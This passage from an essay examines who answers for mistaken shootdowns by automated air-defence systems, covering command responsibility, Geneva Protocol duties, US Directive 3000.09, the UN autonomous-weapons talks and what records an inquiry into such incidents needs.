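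Formal punishment after the four shootdowns supports Elish only weakly. The Patriot crews did not become scapegoats in court, and Rogers received a medal. The AWACS officer who stood trial comes closest to being a scapegoat, because he had not fired and the families of the dead thought many other people were at fault. More often, nobody faced serious punishment, including those who had designed the equipment or accepted its known faults. Devitt describes a similar problem, citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed "many hands" among the obstacles to accountability for computers. When dozens of people each contribute a little, an organisation can find fault with its procedures without identifying anyone who should have changed them.

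### The reply that commanders and states still answer

Defenders of automated weapons can argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a machine's operator belongs to a chain of command, which belongs to a state. The Pentagon takes roughly this view. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official who said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

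This is convincing as a rule about who must answer, because a commander can't transfer a duty to a computer by switching it on. Devitt cites an argument that commanders need enough control over a weapon to prevent violations by their forces, which means understanding its limits and restricting where and for how long it operates. They may also need to supervise it more closely when many civilians are nearby. That argument would cover the officer who activates automatic engagement beneath an airway.

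Criminal law provides limited grounds for holding a commander responsible for a wrong identification. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. But an honest misidentification is usually not a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't make a commander liable for its errors. A national military court can still try someone for negligence or dereliction of duty, as a US Air Force court-martial did in 1995.

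A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual was at fault. This makes compensation possible without having to find a guilty operator, which helps when the error had several small causes. But a state can pay without admitting liability or disciplining anyone, as happened in the Iran Air settlement. If the armed force also leaves the identification threshold unchanged, the next crew faces the same risk of error.

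I think the choice between operator, commander and designer is partly a false one.

The commander and the operator each answer for a separate act. Blaming a commander for activating a badly tested system doesn't excuse an operator who had time to check the target's height and didn't.

### What the law requires of a display

The law of armed conflict places three relevant duties on attackers. The best-known versions are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts the basic duties of distinction and precaution as binding.

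**Distinction** means directing attacks only at military targets. A system that can label an aircraft only "friend" or "hostile" makes this harder because it has no label for an airliner. All four displays therefore need to include "civilian" as a separate possibility, and an automatic mode needs criteria that a civilian aircraft won't meet.

**Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify the target, and cancelling an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For combat at sea or in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions". Feasibility depends partly on the equipment. A crew that can see a height graph at a glance has little excuse for not looking, but it may not have time to find a number three menus deep in the last 20 seconds. A designer can thus make a lawful decision easier or harder before any war starts. The duty is also a reason to make a radio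 call when there is time, and to provide a control that can abort a missile in flight.

**The presumption of civilian status** applies when doubt remains. In the Protocol, it covers people and objects such as houses and schools. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a non-binding expert statement of the law of war at sea, applies a similar presumption to civil airliners that might be helping the enemy. The Pentagon revised its own manual in 2023 to require commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the information indicates otherwise. Devitt points out that such a rule makes forces more dependent on their data and automation, which supply the information used to rebut the presumption.

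For this reason, a display should keep doubt visible. A lock or a single suggested identity hides it. Vincennes labelled the airliner "Unidentified, assumed hostile", which starts from the opposite assumption. Navies defend such labels as self-defence, and Britain declared when it joined the Protocol that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The law gives no percentage for how much doubt is too much, and lawyers disagree about it.

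It does, however, limit the weighing of harms behind a firing threshold. In the earlier example of a missile that might hit a camp, a 2% chance was enough to justify a shot. If the other 98% includes airliners, a commander could hardly claim to have resolved the doubt. A probable airliner is not a lawful target, even if holding fire has the greater expected harm.

These duties offer less protection to friendly military aircraft, because the principle of distinction protects civilians. Rules of engagement and military discipline, rather than the law of armed conflict, therefore determined how the US Navy should treat the crew of USS Gettysburg.

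### US policy under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. As of March 2026, its latest revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status. Such an interface should reveal IFF faults like the one that went undetected on Gettysburg.

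Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and prioritise targets, but it engages only those an operator has selected. Automatic engagement is therefore autonomous even if someone can veto the shot, while a lock that needs approval is semi-autonomous.

Senior officials must normally review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis largely fit that exemption. An uncrewed fighter that chose its own targets would therefore be more likely to get this review than a system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Exempt systems still have to meet the directive's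 standards for design and testing.

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This applies to the commander as well as the person at the console. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although the official who spoke to NOTUS said that it "maintains" that one has always been there. "Appropriate" judgment can mean approving a class of targets in advance.

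On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The memorandum's section on accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't mention mistaken shots.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire. He included harm caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support software, as well as by autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). This matters because an operator who accepts a wrong recommendation can do as much damage as an automatic mode. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of system and argue that objections to one don't always apply to the other. That is a good reason to write different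 rules for ranked lists and automatic weapons, but ranked lists still need rules.

Others want to change the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system, which would include identification software that runs on a separate computer. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing categories, which people often confuse. The broader definition would make it harder to move a consequential classification into software that nobody reviews as a weapon, but it could also subject ordinary map displays to a slow approval process.

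US doctrine seems to be moving towards more automation. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting guidance approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The guidance acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

### The UN talks

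Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. In November, the treaty's members agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the members did not commit to binding rules, although most countries supported such rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

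The negotiators disagreed about whether there is a gap in existing law. According to ThePrint, the chair said some participants wanted new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Others could answer that there is no gap because states and individuals already bear those obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey told the group that the report's references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

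The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an expert group's working draft of a possible agreement, applies distinction, proportionality and precautions to autonomous weapons and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commenting on a draft from the following summer, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed to requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would help investigators most, since it could let them connect a wrong label to the data and settings that produced it.

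The draft definition covers systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, which would exclude most of the four options. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a concern that the word "identify" could narrow the scope. For example, a government might argue that the definition excludes a missile battery that selected and engaged a target itself but received the label "hostile" from another unit.

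| Design | Law of armed conflict | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data display | Applies to the attack | Applies if it is part of a covered weapon system | Outside |
| Warning | Applies to the attack | Applies if it is part of a covered weapon system | Outside |
| Ranked recommendations | Applies to the attack | Applies if built into the weapon; doubtful for separate software | Outside |
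| Lock with human approval | Applies to the attack | Applies; semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Automatic engagement | Applies to the attack | Applies; autonomous | Covered |

The proposed rules are thus strictest for systems that fire by themselves. If an operator approved a wrong lock in two seconds, the UN draft would probably not cover the system, even if the approval had no effect on the result.

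### What a fair inquiry would need on record

Fogarty could correct the Vincennes crew's memories only because the ship's tapes survived. The Patriot battalion's recorders weren't working in 2003, so it is still hard to establish what its crews saw.

A useful record would begin well before the shot and include:

- the sensor data, and the exact picture on each operator's screen at each moment
- the software version, operating mode, thresholds and base rates, with the names of the people who approved them
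- test results and known faults, and who had received them
- voice circuits, button presses and the time at which each operator opened a data page
- the crew's training, orders and hours on watch
- earlier false alarms and refused shots, including those that harmed nobody

With the first two items, investigators could run the same software on the same data and change one setting at a time. If the label stays "hostile" under every reasonable threshold, the sensor data or the model is more likely the cause. If a slightly higher threshold changes it to "unknown", the person who chose the setting has more to explain. This works only if engineers keep an exact copy of each model, which is easy to forget when they retrain it between flights.

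Records can also mislead if they cover only the operator. Devitt examines a promotional video in which Palantir, an American software company, promises that its military AI platform will keep a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do. The public material doesn't explain how operators can check the AI's answers. A log would then show who clicked "approve" but not whether they had any means of spotting the error, so an operator could be blamed for a mistake they had no way to catch.

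Interviews can fill in what the log leaves out. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to an established technique in which an interviewer takes someone through a past decision step by step. An investigator might ask what the operator believed the machine could identify, whether refusing seemed possible, and what would have happened to someone who refused too often. Holding these interviews before witnesses see the recordings makes sense, because people easily adjust their memories to match what they see.

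Witnesses will say less if they expect a prosecution. The US Air Force therefore runs safety investigations separately from those that can lead to discipline, and promises some witnesses confidentiality. This helps investigators find faults quickly, but families may never hear the full testimony. An outside body can help if it has access. Three years after the Black Hawk shootdown, GAO corrected part of the official account, but the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who had decided whom to prosecute.

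NOTUS describes a Senate defence bill that would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. The bill had stalled by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as an incident. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 directive's definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". That may not cover a crew that fires at an airliner it believes to be a fighter, because the crew intends to hit that track. A reporting rule should state that this counts as an incident, whether the wrong identity came from a lock, a ranked list or something a colleague said.
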